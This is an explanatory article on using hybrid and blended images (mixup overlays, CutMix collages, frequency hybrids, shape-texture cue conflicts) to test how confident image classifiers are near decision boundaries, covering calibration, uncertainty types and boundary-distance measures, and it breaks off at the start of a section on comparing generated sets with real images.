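# Hybrid images as tests of image classifier confidence, and the limits of their realism

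## Classifier confidence, decision boundaries and images that fit two classes

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or healthy and diseased lungs. For each picture, it outputs a class and a number between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the probability that the class is right. A hybrid image has features of two or more classes. Researchers make hybrids to check whether the number falls when it should, and some train classifiers on hybrids to lower it.

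Some people would read a handwritten digit with a closed upper loop and a lower loop that almost closes as an 8, and others as a 9. Nothing in the image settles which one the writer meant. In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues used a computer to generate digits with features of both. They expect a good two-class classifier to output a score near 0 or 1 for a clear digit and near 0.5 for one of these. If half of all such shapes are 8s and half are 9s, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, so a confidence well above 0.5 overstates its chance of being right. The right score does depend on the digit, though. If 70 out of 100 people who drew this exact shape meant an 8, the classifier should output 0.7 for the 8.

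### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class. Raw scores can take any size and sign, so a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With three classes and scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class 1 is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

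Suppose a classifier has only the classes 8, 9 and 3. The table shows its output for one digit on which 8 and 9 score equally and another on which 8 scores two points higher.

| | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores, 8 and 9 level | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Scores, 8 two points higher | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |

The confidence of the classifier is the largest of these probabilities, so 0.488 for the first digit and 0.876 for the second. Because of the exponential, a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in probability: two points multiply the ratio between two classes by about 7.4. (A two-class classifier often has a single output instead, the probability of one class. An output of 0.03 then means a confidence of 0.97 in the other class.)

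Softmax probabilities must also sum to 1 across the listed classes, with no option for "none of these". Given a picture of a shoe, this classifier still divides the probability among 8, 9 and 3, so its confidence is at least one third.

### Calibration and overconfidence

The formula does not guarantee that 0.876 is a true probability, so whether it behaves like one has to be measured. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If its confidence is higher than its accuracy, it is overconfident. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

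*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a recent example of overconfidence. It used a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On 1,000 images held back from the training pool, the network's mean confidence was 0.981 and its accuracy was 92.4%. If its confidence had matched its accuracy, it would have made about 19 mistakes, but it made 76. On the official test set of 10,000 images, its accuracy was 92.92% and its expected calibration error was 0.0488. The exact size of the gap means little because this is one training run of one architecture, but Gogulapati describes such overconfidence as usual.

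The same network's confidence was still useful. Of its 708 errors on the test set, only 8 were among the 5,000 most confident predictions. So a classifier can rank its predictions well even when its confidence values are too high. The ranking is enough to pick out the least confident tenth of images for a human to check, but a confidence of 0.98 can't be read as a 2% chance of error.

Calibration describes a whole set of predictions, and a standard test set has exactly one label per image. A classifier could be well calibrated on such a set and still output 0.99 for a digit that could be read as either an 8 or a 9, because the set contains hardly any images like that. Teixeira and colleagues therefore use "overconfidence" more specifically, to mean high certainty on ambiguous images. Measuring it requires images for which the output is known in advance to belong near 0.5.

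### The boundary belongs to the classifier, the ambiguity to the image

The first digit in the table lies on a decision boundary, the set of images for which a particular classifier gives two classes the same probability, higher than any other class's. Retraining the classifier from a different random start changes the scores and moves the boundary, even though the digit is unchanged.

*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous series of images generated to run from one concept to another, similar in spirit to the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit. The study compared where along each series people and classifiers switched from one answer to the other. The classifiers' switching point differed from both the people's switching point and the midpoint of the series. "Halfway between two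 classes" can therefore mean at least three different places, which are the classifier's switching point, the viewer's switching point and the midpoint of the generated series.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, define ambiguity without reference to any classifier. An image x is truly ambiguous exactly when P(c|x) > 0 for at least two classes, where P(c|x) is the probability that x really belongs to class c. For example, many identical copies of an image could turn up, some labelled 8 and others 9, with every label correct. P(c|x) is different from the softmax output, which gives every class a probability above zero, so a definition based on the classifier's output would make every image ambiguous.

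The definition is very broad. It includes an image that is an 8 with probability 0.99 and a 9 with probability 0.01, for which a confidence of 0.99 is correct. A test of overconfidence needs images much closer to an even split. Weiss and colleagues kept a generated image for their test set only if its two class probabilities differed by no more than 0.25. The definition also depends on P(c|x), which nobody can observe for a photograph, so a hypothetical perfect expert is used as a stand-in. Weiss and colleagues treat true ambiguity in digits as the same thing as ambiguity to humans, because people know digits thoroughly. That step is much less safe for a lung scan, since a doctor may be unsure because of a lack of knowledge.

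If two classes meet in a zone of truly ambiguous images, one would expect a good classifier's boundary to run through that zone. Weiss and colleagues point out that when the boundary lies outside it, the classifier misclassifies the clear images between the zone and the boundary. More training images from that strip should improve the classifier, while more ambiguous ones may not.

An image close to a classifier's decision boundary isn't necessarily ambiguous to a person. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) describes a search for images of digits for which a classifier gives two classes similar probabilities. The search found such images for most pairs of digits, though not for 0 and 7, and a person could easily read some of them.

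### Five kinds of image that can get low confidence

Low confidence alone is therefore not enough to tell us much about an image. Weiss and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and took the 300 with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. They inspected these by hand and found 18 that might be truly ambiguous. The other 282 included shapes that hardly looked like digits, as well as clear digits for which the classifier had failed to single out one class.

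They explain the main distinctions with a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. One scan simply doesn't hold enough information to decide. It is truly ambiguous, and the program should output a probability that doctor and patient can act on. Another scan shows an implant, and implants were rare in the training data. This scan is out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data represent poorly. There may be a definite right answer, which an expert who recognises the implant can supply, and the scan can then join the training data. A third picture isn't an ultrasound image at all. It is invalid, because nobody could recognise any class of the task in it, and the only sensible response is to refuse it. (Some researchers use "invalid" more loosely, for any out-of-distribution image, even one with an obvious class.)

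An adversarially altered image starts as a clear one, such as an ordinary 8. An attacker computes a slight change to its pixels that makes one particular network classify it as a 9, though a person still sees an 8. Weiss and colleagues note that a change just large enough to cause the error leaves the network's confidence low, whereas a stronger attack can push its confidence in the wrong class close to 100%.

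The remaining images are clear and ordinary but still hard for a particular classifier, like the clear digits among the 282. Cats and dogs are probably an example in CIFAR-10. Gogulapati's network misclassified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, almost a fifth of its errors. People easily tell cats from dogs in normal photographs, but at 32 by 32 pixels a few of those pictures may be hard for people too.

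An image can belong to more than one of these kinds. A computer-made digit between 8 and 9 may be ambiguous and also have a smudged texture that no real digit has, and either could cause low confidence. None of the five kinds guarantees low confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents images that people could not recognize but that leading networks of the time assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence.

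### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers often divide these cases into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing to be predicted, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction. The practical difference is whether more data would help. No number of extra training images will settle whether the almost-closed loop was an 8, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Extra scans with implants would help the network classify the scan that shows an implant, so that uncertainty is epistemic, as is the uncertainty about a clear image of a cat that the network finds hard. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the network's parameters after training.

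Confidence doesn't distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the networks have learned. Suppose ten separately trained networks classify the same digit. If all ten output 0.5 for the 8 and 0.5 for the 9, their average is 0.5 for each. If five output 0.95 for the 8 and the other five output 0.95 for the 9, the average is the same, but this time because confident networks disagree. A common method uses entropy to tell these cases apart. It treats the entropy of the average output as the total uncertainty, which is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) in both cases. It treats the average entropy of the individual outputs as the aleatoric part, which is 0.69 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The remainder, 0 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, reflects the disagreement and counts as the epistemic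 part.

| | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten networks at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Five at 0.95 for 8, five at 0.95 for 9 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

This works in theory, but whether it works on real networks is disputed. *Position* (2025), a position paper about language-model agents, cites experiments in which the supposedly aleatoric estimates and the epistemic ones were about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at predicting disagreement among human labellers. It concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly.

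*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its epistemic estimates followed the model's errors, while its aleatoric estimates were nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimates also followed human disagreement, but only on datasets that recorded it. This suggests that a model can learn where people disagree if the data contain that disagreement, and that ordinary single labels are probably not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

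*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in different ways, and that two terms can't cover all the concepts the field needs. Uncertainty about an invalid image, for example, fits neither term, because a picture of a shoe has no correct digit that more data could reveal and no true split between digits. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, still find no universally accepted definition. Their paper releases 13 partly synthetic datasets so that estimates can be checked against known class probabilities, which nobody has for ordinary photographs.

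### What hybrids are for

Ambiguous images occur naturally. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues collected noisy video stills that people cannot classify with certainty, together with people's judgments of them. They reported that models trained on standard benchmarks do badly on such data. But standard test sets contain few ambiguous images, judging by the 18 digits out of 10,000, and this is the main reason for making hybrids.

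The term "hybrid image" has an older, narrower sense. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, presented still pictures that combine the coarse detail of one image with the fine detail of another, so that their meaning changes with viewing distance. The best-known example looks like Albert Einstein from close up and Marilyn Monroe from across the room. These pictures, which can be called "frequency hybrids", are an unusual special case of images with features of two classes, because most people may see only one thing at any given distance. Borji (2022), in *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans*, showed vision networks 63,000 frequency hybrids built from ten kinds of fruit and found that the networks' predictions roughly matched human perception.

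Many other hybrids are made by a generative model, a network that learns from real images to produce new ones like them. The model makes each image from a list of numbers called its code, and the space of all possible codes is called the latent space. A code partway between those of an 8 and a 9 tends to produce a digit somewhere between the two.

Hybrid images can test a classifier's confidence. *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022) describes such a test for a program that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in images of tissue. The researchers trained a generative model on real tissue images, then generated images from a region of its latent space between the two cancers, where the tissue looked like neither in particular. They grouped these images into artificial slides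 of 1,000 each, gave each slide one of the two diagnoses at random, and mixed varying amounts of the slides into the training and validation data. Because the diagnoses were random, there was nothing to learn from these slides, and a good measure of uncertainty should have excluded them as low-confidence.

The other use of hybrid images is to train classifiers to be less confident. *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes images that fuse what a network has learned about two classes, such as a fish and a hen that develop from different parts of the same picture. A fused image cannot be confidently assigned to either class. The paper proposes training classifiers on these images to improve their confidence estimates and to let them reject an image, which softmax alone does not allow.

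## Blends made directly from two photographs

Hybrid images can be made from two photographs with simple image processing, without a generative model. Most such methods have a setting for how much of each photograph goes in. What people see in the blend often doesn't follow that proportion, so it isn't a reliable target for a classifier's confidence. An even blend of a cat and a dog, for example, shouldn't automatically get 0.5 for each class. Most experiments with these blends recorded only which class the classifier chose, not how confident it was.

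### Overlaying two pictures

The most direct method is to take a weighted average of the two pictures, pixel by pixel:

x = λa + (1 − λ)b

Here a and b are the pictures, x is the blend, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of a. The table shows the calculation for two pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture a | 1.0 | 0.2 |
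| Picture b | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Blend with λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Blend with λ = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.32 |

The result looks like a double exposure. A person sees a faint cat and a faint dog on top of each other, rather than one animal halfway between them. How visible each animal is depends on its contrast in the original photograph as well as on the blend weights. If the cat's outline differs from its background by 0.8 and the dog's by only 0.2, an even blend reduces these differences to 0.4 and 0.1, so the cat is still easier to see.

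This way of blending photographs comes from mixup, a training method that blends the labels in the same proportion as the pictures. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) warns that the blends can be out-of-distribution and that two different pairs of pictures may produce the same blend with different labels.

If a classifier gets both original pictures right, its output has to change from one class to the other somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 0, and the change can be very abrupt. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) measures this as the distance across the decision boundary along a straight line between images of different classes. If a classifier gives the cat class more than 0.9 until λ falls to 0.52, and less than 0.1 once λ reaches 0.48, only 4% of the line gets low confidence. If the same strip lies around λ = 0.3 instead, the even blend (λ = 0.5)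 gets a confident answer. The paper found that thin boundaries were associated with poor robustness to adversarially altered and out-of-distribution images, and that training with mixup made the boundary thicker.

### Finding where a medical classifier switches

In *MedISure*, Byfield, Poulett and colleagues (2023) used overlays to test medical image classifiers, a method they call Mix-Up Boundary Analysis (MUBA). The idea comes from ordinary software testing, in which faults often occur at values where a program is supposed to change its behaviour.

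For their main test, they started with ResNet152V2, a large network already trained on ImageNet (a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). They added a few layers and trained it further on 253 brain images, 155 with a tumour and 98 without. The test set held 21 images with a tumour and 17 without. They paired every image from one group with every image from the other and overlaid each pair at 60 different weights, making 21,420 overlays.

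When the predicted class changed between two neighbouring overlays of a pair, Byfield and colleagues counted the midpoint of the two weights as a boundary point. A histogram of these points shows where the classifier tends to switch, and a second shows the weights at which it makes errors. The researchers expect the switch to be centred on 0.5. A boundary in the middle leaves equal room on both sides, so a small disturbance to a test image is least likely to push it into the wrong class.

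MUBA needs only the predicted class, so an outside auditor can apply it to a commercial product without access to the product's weights or confidence scores. But the histograms don't show whether confidence fell near the point where the predicted class changes. A classifier that jumps from 0.99 for "tumour" to 0.99 for "no tumour" gets the same histogram as one that passes gradually through 0.5.

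The best brain model was 97% accurate. It switched predictions slightly below 0.5, and most of its errors were around 0.5. A weaker model with 71% accuracy switched at about 0.3 on average, and its errors were less symmetrical. Byfield and colleagues also tested a model that classified breast images as benign, malignant or normal with 80% accuracy. For pairs that included a normal image, the average switch was close to 0.5, but some switches clustered where the normal image still made up 80% to 100% of the overlay.

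The direction of the brain models' bias is harder to determine. The left side of the histograms holds overlays made mostly from tumour-free images. The best model switches slightly left of 0.5, which Byfield and colleagues interpret as a tendency to report tumours that aren't there. That makes sense, because this model already reports a tumour when the tumour image has less than half the weight. But by the same logic, the weaker model's switch at 0.3 should mean an even stronger tendency to report tumours, and they interpret it as a bias towards finding none. The two interpretations contradict each other unless the axis is reversed for the weaker model.

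I would also question whether 0.5 is the right target for this task.

An overlay with 40% of the tumour image still contains a tumour, at 40% of its original contrast, and a radiologist might reasonably report it. An "error" here presumably means that the prediction differs from the class of the image with more weight, but a classifier that predicts a tumour for such an overlay isn't clearly wrong. The test set also has only 38 images, so 97% accuracy corresponds to a single mistake, and all 21,420 overlays reuse those images.

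Byfield and colleagues acknowledge that overlays don't necessarily resemble real test images. They defend the overlays with a two-dimensional map of the network's internal features. On this map, the overlays filled the gap between the two classes, and most of the wrong predictions lay around the switching points. This is reasonable evidence that MUBA finds the boundary along the path from one image to the other, but it doesn't show that real patients' scans ever fall on that path.

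### When a blend looks like a third class

Some overlays look like a clear example of a class that neither picture belongs to. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show that an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look much like an 8. They call the problem "manifold intrusion", where the manifold is the set of all images that are valid examples of some class. A blend intrudes if it is in this set but has the wrong label, as when mixup labels the apparent 8 as half 1 and half 5.

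*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) uses the term only for blends that coincide with a third class. Guo and colleagues define it more broadly, to include an even blend of a 1 and a 5 that looks like a 5.

Guo and colleagues prove that mixed labels can't be right for such blends, assuming that every valid image has exactly one correct label. If the blend is a valid image, one class must have probability 1, but Mixup gives λ to one class and 1 − λ to the other, both above zero. The assumption rules out ambiguous images, so the proof applies only to blends that look unambiguous.

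These blends are a problem for testing as well as for training. Most people would read the blend of a 1 and a 5 as an 8. If a classifier does the same and outputs 0.98 for "8", a tester who expects 0.5 for each of the original digits will record it as overconfident.

It's not clear how often this happens. With its default setting, mixup did not improve on ordinary training on four of the eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tried. On MNIST, for example, the error rate rose from 0.52% to 0.57%. They suspect intrusion is responsible, but this evidence is indirect, and the intrusions they picture are all digits. White strokes on a black background can easily combine into another digit, whereas two overlaid photographs of animals seem unlikely to produce a clean picture of a third animal.

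Their remedy, AdaMixUp, adds a network that learns to tell blends from real images and another that chooses blending weights to keep the two distinguishable. It had a lower error rate than mixup on all eight datasets. On MNIST, it learned weights very close to one half, which produce blends that look obviously different from real digits. AdaMixUp therefore avoids wrong labels by keeping the blends unrealistic. Someone who wants a hybrid that could pass for a real image needs the blends AdaMixUp is designed to avoid, and has to check what each one shows.

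### Cutting and pasting

CutMix, another method designed for training, replaces a rectangle in one picture with the same rectangle from another, so each pixel comes from only one picture. The label is split in proportion to the area each picture covers. If a 112 by 112 pixel patch from a dog picture goes into a 224 by 224 pixel cat picture, it covers a quarter of the area, and the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog.

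Each piece of the image is realistic, but the whole isn't, because the patch has straight edges and the dog's muzzle may be where the cat's shoulder should be. The fur inside the patch is real dog fur at full contrast, without the transparency of an overlay. The patch's area is also a poor guide to what the image shows. The label is 25% dog whether the patch contains the dog's entire face or only the lawn behind it, and whether it covers the cat's face or an empty corner.

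When both faces are visible, a person would say that the picture shows a cat and a dog, rather than hesitate between the two. A softmax classifier can't give both classes a high probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. It could output 0.5 for each class either because one animal might be a cat or a dog, or because both animals are plainly there. Low confidence on a collage is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would treat a single ambiguous animal.

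The cuts may also lower confidence by themselves. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut single photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, so no second class was present. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, kept 83% of its original accuracy with a three-by-three grid but 28% with a six-by-six grid. People kept 97% and 76%, respectively.

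Pasting one rectangle into a photograph changes it much less than cutting it into 36 pieces and shuffling them. The pasting could still lower confidence by itself, so a test on these collages should include a control in which the patch comes from another picture of the same class. If confidence falls just as far when a patch from one cat picture is pasted into another, the cause is the pasting and not the mixture of classes.

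The experiment by Burgert and colleagues takes some account of confidence, because it counted a network's answer as correct only if the right class had a probability above 0.5. When they used the most probable class instead, the pattern was nearly the same. Most of the effect therefore seems to be a change in which class the network ranks first.

### Coarse detail from one picture, fine detail from another

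Frequency hybrids, such as the picture of Einstein and Monroe, combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. Frequency is how often a pattern of light and dark repeats across the picture, so broad areas of shading have a low frequency, while fur and sharp edges have a high one. Schyns and Oliva used these hybrids as early as 1994 to study how people recognise scenes.

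A low-pass filter blurs a picture, which leaves only the coarse detail. A high-pass filter keeps what the blur removes. If L stands for blurring, the hybrid is

x = L(a) + (b − L(b)).

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose their brightness values are 0.9 and 0.7 in picture a, and 0.3 and 0.5 in picture b, and that blurring replaces each pair with its average.

| | Left pixel | Right pixel |
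| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse detail of a | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fine detail of b | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Hybrid | 0.7 | 0.9 |

From far away, the eye can't separate the two pixels and receives their average, 0.8, which is the average of picture a. From close up, the right pixel is visibly brighter than the left one, as in picture b, although it was darker in picture a. This is why a hybrid image looks different at different distances. As the viewer steps back, the hybrid takes up a smaller angle in the eye, until the fine detail is too small to see and only the coarse picture remains. From close up, the sharp outlines dominate, and the coarse picture looks more like shadows behind them.

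Shrinking a hybrid image to fit a classifier's input size acts like stepping back from it, because fine detail is lost. Many networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A hybrid shrunk from 1,000 pixels across to 224 loses any pattern that repeated within fewer than about nine of the original pixels. Two networks with different input sizes may therefore in effect receive different pictures.

The networks in Borji's test roughly matched human perception, but it is less clear how confident they should be. If nine out of ten people see a banana at a given size, a confidence of 0.9 in "banana" is appropriate, even though the image also contains the coarse detail of an apple. An even split would be right only around the size at which people switch from seeing one fruit to seeing the other. Testing confidence with frequency hybrids would therefore require human answers at each size.

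A good frequency hybrid also takes some care to make. Oliva and colleagues had to find two pictures that fitted together and align them by hand. *Factorized Diffusion* (2024) describes a newer method, in which a generative model produces the coarse and fine parts together from text descriptions, and reports that its hybrids matched their descriptions better than the earlier ones did. The strength of the blur controls the balance between the two subjects, much as λ does in an overlay. A weaker blur keeps more of the coarse picture's detail and makes that picture more prominent.

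### The shape of one object with the texture of another

The best-known experiment with blended photographs is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, recognised objects by shape, as people mostly do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

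They made the images with style transfer, which uses a trained network to compare pictures. The network's internal features respond to things like edges and patches of fur, each at some position in the picture. To capture the shape of the cat, the method records how strongly each feature responds at each position. To capture the texture of the elephant skin, it records how strongly pairs of features respond together:

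Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the response of feature i at position k. The sum runs over all positions, so G shows which features occur together but not where. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until the image's responses at each position are close to those of the cat and its G is close to that of the elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. For man-made objects, the texture picture showed many copies of the object, such as a crowd of bottles. They used only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. They made 1,280 blends from these pictures, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category. They left 80 blends out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category and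 so did not conflict.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The table shows how the answers split between shape and texture, leaving out those that matched neither.

| | Shape | Texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
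| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In a separate experiment, another group of people told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture still showed a substantial preference for shape. Geirhos and colleagues shifted a network's preference toward shape by training a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced each picture's texture with that of a random painting. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

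These percentages count winning classes and ignore confidence. Geirhos and colleagues do give the probabilities for one example, from a standard ResNet-50:

| | Most probable classes |
| --- | --- |
| Elephant skin alone | Indian elephant 81.4%, indri (a lemur) 10.3%, black swan 8.2% |
| Cat alone | Tabby cat 71.1%, grey fox 17.3%, Siamese cat 3.3% |
| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant 63.9%, indri 26.4%, black swan 9.6% |

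The network's confidence in "elephant" fell from 81.4% for the elephant skin to 63.9% for the blend. The lost probability went to the lemur and the swan, leaving almost nothing for the other 997 classes, including all the cats. The full output gives no sign that the network detected the conflict between cat and elephant, although the drop in confidence alone might suggest that it did. This is only one image and one network, but it shows why a test with hybrids should record the probabilities of both intended classes as well as the highest one.

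### The dispute over texture bias

The shape–texture test is still in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for instance, calculates the same score, the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. But recent critics doubt that the score measures what it is supposed to.

Many of the images are hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well 88 participants agreed on the shapes and textures in the blends. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if people agree no more than by chance. It was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. Style transfer also gives no direct control over the balance between shape and texture. In a keyboard with elephant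 texture, for example, the keyboard is no longer recognisable.

The shape-bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on average 4% of the answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture, and about three quarters matched neither. When they restricted the choice to the test's own categories, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. Calculated from these averages, the shape-bias score is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

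For a test of confidence, whether a network assigns a blend to a third class matters more than which of the two intended classes it picks. A network that picks a third class isn't comparing the two intended ones, and we can't use its confidence to judge whether it detected both.

Burgert and colleagues make three further objections. The supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives networks more evidence for the texture class. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made people more likely to choose the shape class.

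One of Geirhos and colleagues' own experiments lends some support to the point about the background. When they filled the silhouettes of objects with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture became weaker. They caution that these images don't separate shape from texture as clearly as the style-transfer images do. The objection about the icons seems less serious because people kept choosing shapes even when told not to, although silhouette icons could have made that instruction harder to follow.

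Burgert and colleagues propose weakening one kind of information at a time, rather than blending two classes, and measuring the loss in accuracy. They smoothed away texture with an edge-preserving filter and disrupted shape by shuffling pieces of the picture. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the resulting images. The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept.

| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 |
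| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffling than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training removed much of the weakness without changing the architecture.

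This evidence also has two limits, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. By their measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so the networks may have relied on what remained. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

The texture hypothesis still has defenders, who attribute the bias to the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks and don't expect more data to remove it. The strong form of that claim is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 that went from 22% to 81% shape answers when only its training data changed. For newer architectures, the case for texture looks weaker. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined how these networks separate objects from their background and found that randomising the textures made no difference in several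 models. The paper doesn't rule out that they use texture for other purposes.

Kim and colleagues offer a replacement test that shows pure shape and pure texture in separate images. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, close to neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new images are much easier to recognise, partly because Kim and colleagues chose classes with a distinctive shape or texture. Their score is the reciprocal of the correct class's rank, so a correct class ranked second scores 1/2. This score reflects more than which class ranks first, but it doesn't measure confidence, because a correct class in first place scores 1 whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

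When Burgert and colleagues repeated their experiment on other collections, classifiers of medical images depended more on colour, and classifiers of satellite and aerial images more on texture. A blend with the outline of one class and the surface texture of another could therefore be a fairly even mixture for an animal classifier but a clear example of the second class for a farmland classifier.

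## How closeness to the boundary and realism are measured, and why they conflict

Researchers who generate hybrid images usually want them to lie close to a classifier's decision boundary and to look real. They measure closeness from the classifier's output, and realism from image statistics or people's judgments. It is hard to do well on both because an accurate, well-calibrated classifier has very few real images near its boundary. A set of boundary images therefore can't resemble the real data as a whole, so it scores worse on the most common measure of realism even if every image in it is real.

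### Distance from an even split

The usual measure of closeness to the boundary for a two-class classifier is the average confusion distance (ACD). The confusion distance of an image x is |C(x) − 0.5|, where C(x) is the classifier's output, and the ACD is the mean over a set of images. The ACD is 0 if every image lies exactly on the boundary and 0.5 if the classifier is fully confident about every image. Outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give an ACD of 0.25.

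*GASTeNv2* (Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues), which describes a generator of boundary images, counts an image as low-confidence if its distance is below 0.1, meaning an output between 0.4 and 0.6. An ACD below 0.1 for a whole set is a weaker guarantee, because the average can be low even if a few outputs are confident. For example, the outputs 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.85 have an ACD of 0.0875, although the last one is far from the boundary.

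With more than two classes, a single output no longer describes the result. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, define the boundary between n classes as the place where each of them has a probability of 1/n. For two classes out of many, the ideal output is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0, ...), with 0 for every other class. A natural measure of closeness is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from this ideal. For the outputs 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08, it is

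√((0.48 − 0.5)² + (0.44 − 0.5)² + (0.08 − 0)²) = √0.0104 ≈ 0.10.

A fully confident output of (1, 0, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 0.71. The scale differs slightly from ACD's. In a two-class task, for example, an output of 0.6 has a confusion distance of 0.10 but a Euclidean distance of 0.14.

A simpler measure is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.04 in the example, but it leaves out the other classes. The outputs 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 have a gap of only 0.02, yet their Euclidean distance from the ideal is 0.42 because the probability is spread over four classes. If a hybrid is meant to combine a cat and a dog, the ideal should have 0.5 for each of those two classes. Otherwise, an image that the classifier places between a frog and a deer would get an excellent score.

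All these measures describe one classifier's output, not how ambiguous an image looks to people. They also don't show how much an image would have to change to reach the boundary. If the output jumps from one class to the other, a tiny change to the image can move the confusion distance from 0.5 to 0.

### Comparing a whole set with real images

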